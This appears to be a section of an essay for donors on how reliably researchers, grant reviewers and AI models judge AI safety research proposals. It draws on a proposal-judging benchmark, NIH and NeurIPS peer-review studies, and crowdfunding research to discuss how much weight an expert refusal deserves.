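The best test of how well people judge AI safety proposals is a benchmark called *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026). An AI model wrote 135 research proposals, using questions drawn mostly from real proposals pitched to Anthropic's research fellows. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

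Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, researchers who reported strong confidence agreed 68 percent of the time with colleagues who hadn't taken part in their discussion, but they were strongly confident in only about 18 percent of comparisons. Across all the revised judgments, agreement was 49 percent. So the discussions made strong confidence a better sign that others would agree, but they didn't increase agreement overall.

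For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores matched these labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. That figure applies only to fairly clear cases, because the benchmark left out a much larger number of unclear ones.

Agreement isn't the same as accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two judges each pick it with probability *p*, making independent mistakes. They agree with probability

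*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 53 percent then means that each judge is right about 62 percent of the time, and agreement of 77 percent means about 87 percent. If the better proposal does twice as much good as the other, following a judge who is right 62 percent of the time does 8 percent more good than tossing a coin, and following one who is right 87 percent of the time does 25 percent more. These figures are optimistic because researchers who share a mistaken assumption will agree without being right, and 53 percent is so close to 50 that it may reflect no skill.

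The recorded discussions give some idea of why researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A donor can avoid some of these mistakes by reading twice or asking the applicant. But more careful reading won't settle disagreements that came from different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations (23 percent), or from different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success (21 percent).

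Professional grantmakers might do better than these researchers, who had little time. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The proposals also had no human authors, so the test shows how little people can learn from a proposal alone, when they can't ask for references or consider who would do the work. Assessing the applicants is much of what professionals add, but the applicants are also what small donors say they know best.

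### Asking an AI model instead

A donor without expert friends might ask an AI model which proposal is better. On the 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60 percent of the time, and the lowest matched them about 41 percent of the time. The margin of error was roughly 10 points either way, so most models were indistinguishable from random guessing and Fable 5 was only narrowly better.

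A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it judges proposals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of working independently, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance. With so few pairs, a score somewhat below half could come from bad luck or a consistent bias. Models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

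Fable 5 did better on pairs of projects that address different questions, which is the comparison donors usually make. It matched the labels on 69 percent of 74 such pairs. It also improved with more time to reason, from 48 percent at the lowest setting to 60 percent at the highest. A donor who gives a suitable model time to reason might therefore get some useful advice, though the 69 percent comes from one model on a subset of a small test.

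It is also unclear whether the best model is worse than a single researcher. A reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their answers and the models hadn't, and one of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Before the discussions, the researchers barely agreed with one another, although this was measured across all the proposals, not just the 92 clearer pairs.

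A donor who still wants a model to compare two proposals should ask twice, reversing their order the second time. Reversing the order moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, and a preference that flips with the order is no guide to which proposal is better. Showing the model examples of the donor's past favourites may not help much, because models given examples of researchers' preferences often used crude rules, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked.

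Instructions can also change how strict a model is without making it much better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot unsound machine learning proposals. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3, an older open model, caught only about 5 percent of the proposals that experts considered unsound, so a donor would learn almost nothing from an enthusiastic answer by such a model. A more aggressive prompt raised this to 56 percent, but the model also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals.

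Models may be more useful for narrower tasks. A donor could reasonably ask a model to look for flaws in an experiment, find similar earlier work or list questions for the applicant, then check the answers and decide without it. This help doesn't replace talking to someone who has worked with the applicant.

### Peer review in other fields

Studies of science funding are much larger and have results. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks scientists to score applications on a standard scale and write down each one's strengths and weaknesses. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018) recreated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement among the reviewers about which applications were better. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than two reviewers' scores for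 different applications. The reviewers also disagreed about what score a given number of weaknesses should lead to.

This is evidence against the idea that scoring sheets would fix AI safety grantmaking, since both these reviewers and the researchers in TASTE had detailed instructions. Written criteria could still help applicants understand what a funder wants. But the study of NIH applications was a hard test, because the agency had eventually funded all 25. Reviewers who can't rank good applications may still be able to tell them from bad ones.

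Two studies of grant outcomes support that reading. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among funded projects, a review score one standard deviation worse went with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications and 14 percent fewer later patents, even after they adjusted for the applicant's past record and institution. So reviewers seemed to find useful information in the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

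Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20 percent, because the NIH was by then turning down most applications and had to choose among strong ones. Within that group, the scores predicted productivity poorly. The two results are compatible because reviewers can tell strong applications from middling ones but can't rank the strong ones well. Neither study could follow the applications that the NIH refused, and citations are a rough measure of value.

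Machine learning is closer to AI safety, and its largest conferences have tested their own reviewers. In 2021, NeurIPS gave about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23 percent of these papers. Random choices would have produced disagreement on roughly 38 percent, since the conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions. Repeating the process would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

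*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) followed up the papers from a similar experiment run in 2014. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. The paper concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Scott Alexander noticed something similar in his own grants, where his doubts were nearly always right.

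These reviewers judged finished papers, which should be easier than judging plans. AI safety grantmakers' job is also harder because they have to compare projects as different as a lobbying group, a training course and a theory paper. But they can interview applicants and call references, which conference reviewers can't do.

### Crowds and experts

The best-known comparison between professional funders and ordinary people giving their own money comes from theatre. In *Wisdom or Madness?*, Mollick and Nanda (2016) asked experienced arts evaluators which theatre projects they would have funded among those that had sought money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The crowd and the experts agreed more than chance would predict. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have refused. Projects that only the crowd liked had about as much commercial and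 critical success as those that both liked.

This supports the claim that professionals reject good projects that many small donors would fund. But theatre backers are also the audience, so their enthusiasm is some evidence that a play will find one, whereas an AI safety donor isn't the customer for an interpretability paper. A bad play also does little damage. Kickstarter pays out only if a project reaches its target, so one enthusiast normally can't get a project funded if everyone else dislikes it. A private donor writing a $20,000 cheque has no such safeguard, so the unilateralist's curse applies much more to that donor than to a Kickstarter crowd.

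### How much a refusal should count

If experts in AI safety judge roughly as these reviewers do, a refusal on a close call should change a donor's mind less than the earlier example assumed. In that example, the professionals refused 60 percent of good projects and 90 percent of bad ones, so a refusal lowered the chance that a project was good from 30 to 22 percent. If they are less discerning, and refuse 70 percent of good projects and 80 percent of bad ones, the chance falls only to 27 percent. With the same values for good and bad projects as before, a refused project is then worth 1.09 per dollar, just above the funding bar, instead of 0.89.

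The donor's own reading of the proposal isn't necessarily any better. If ten safety researchers can barely agree about research plans, an amateur has little reason to trust a strong feeling about one. When several projects look similarly good, it makes more sense to choose by something easier to find out than which is best, such as whether anyone else is likely to fund them or whether the applicant will have to take another job next month. The studies of reviewers didn't test personal knowledge of the applicant, and the regrantors' best early grants suggest that it can help.

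A refusal because of fraud or misconduct should count for far more. Reviewers can't see faked data or mistreated colleagues in a proposal, so their low agreement about proposals isn't evidence that this information is unreliable. Good evidence from one former colleague should outweigh any number of favourable reviews, and professionals are more likely to have heard from that colleague.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a grant could do. Suppose 2 percent of applicants are hiding something that would do damage worth 20 times a $20,000 grant, for an expected loss of $8,000 per grant. If two hours of calls to people the applicant didn't suggest would catch half of these cases, the calls would save $4,000 on average and take $200 of the donor's time. If the worst outcome is the loss of a $500 gift for computing power, the same calls would save $5 on average.

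Judgments about whether a project could do harm fall in between. A claim that a paper would help people build more dangerous AI is a prediction, and experts may disagree about it as much as they do about merit. But the harm from funding a dangerous project can't always be undone, whereas a donor who wrongly refuses a good project loses only that project, and another donor may still fund it. A donor who hears such a warning should ask how exactly the project would do harm and check the answer with someone who knows the subject and has no stake in the grant. If that person also finds it plausible, the donor should fund something else.
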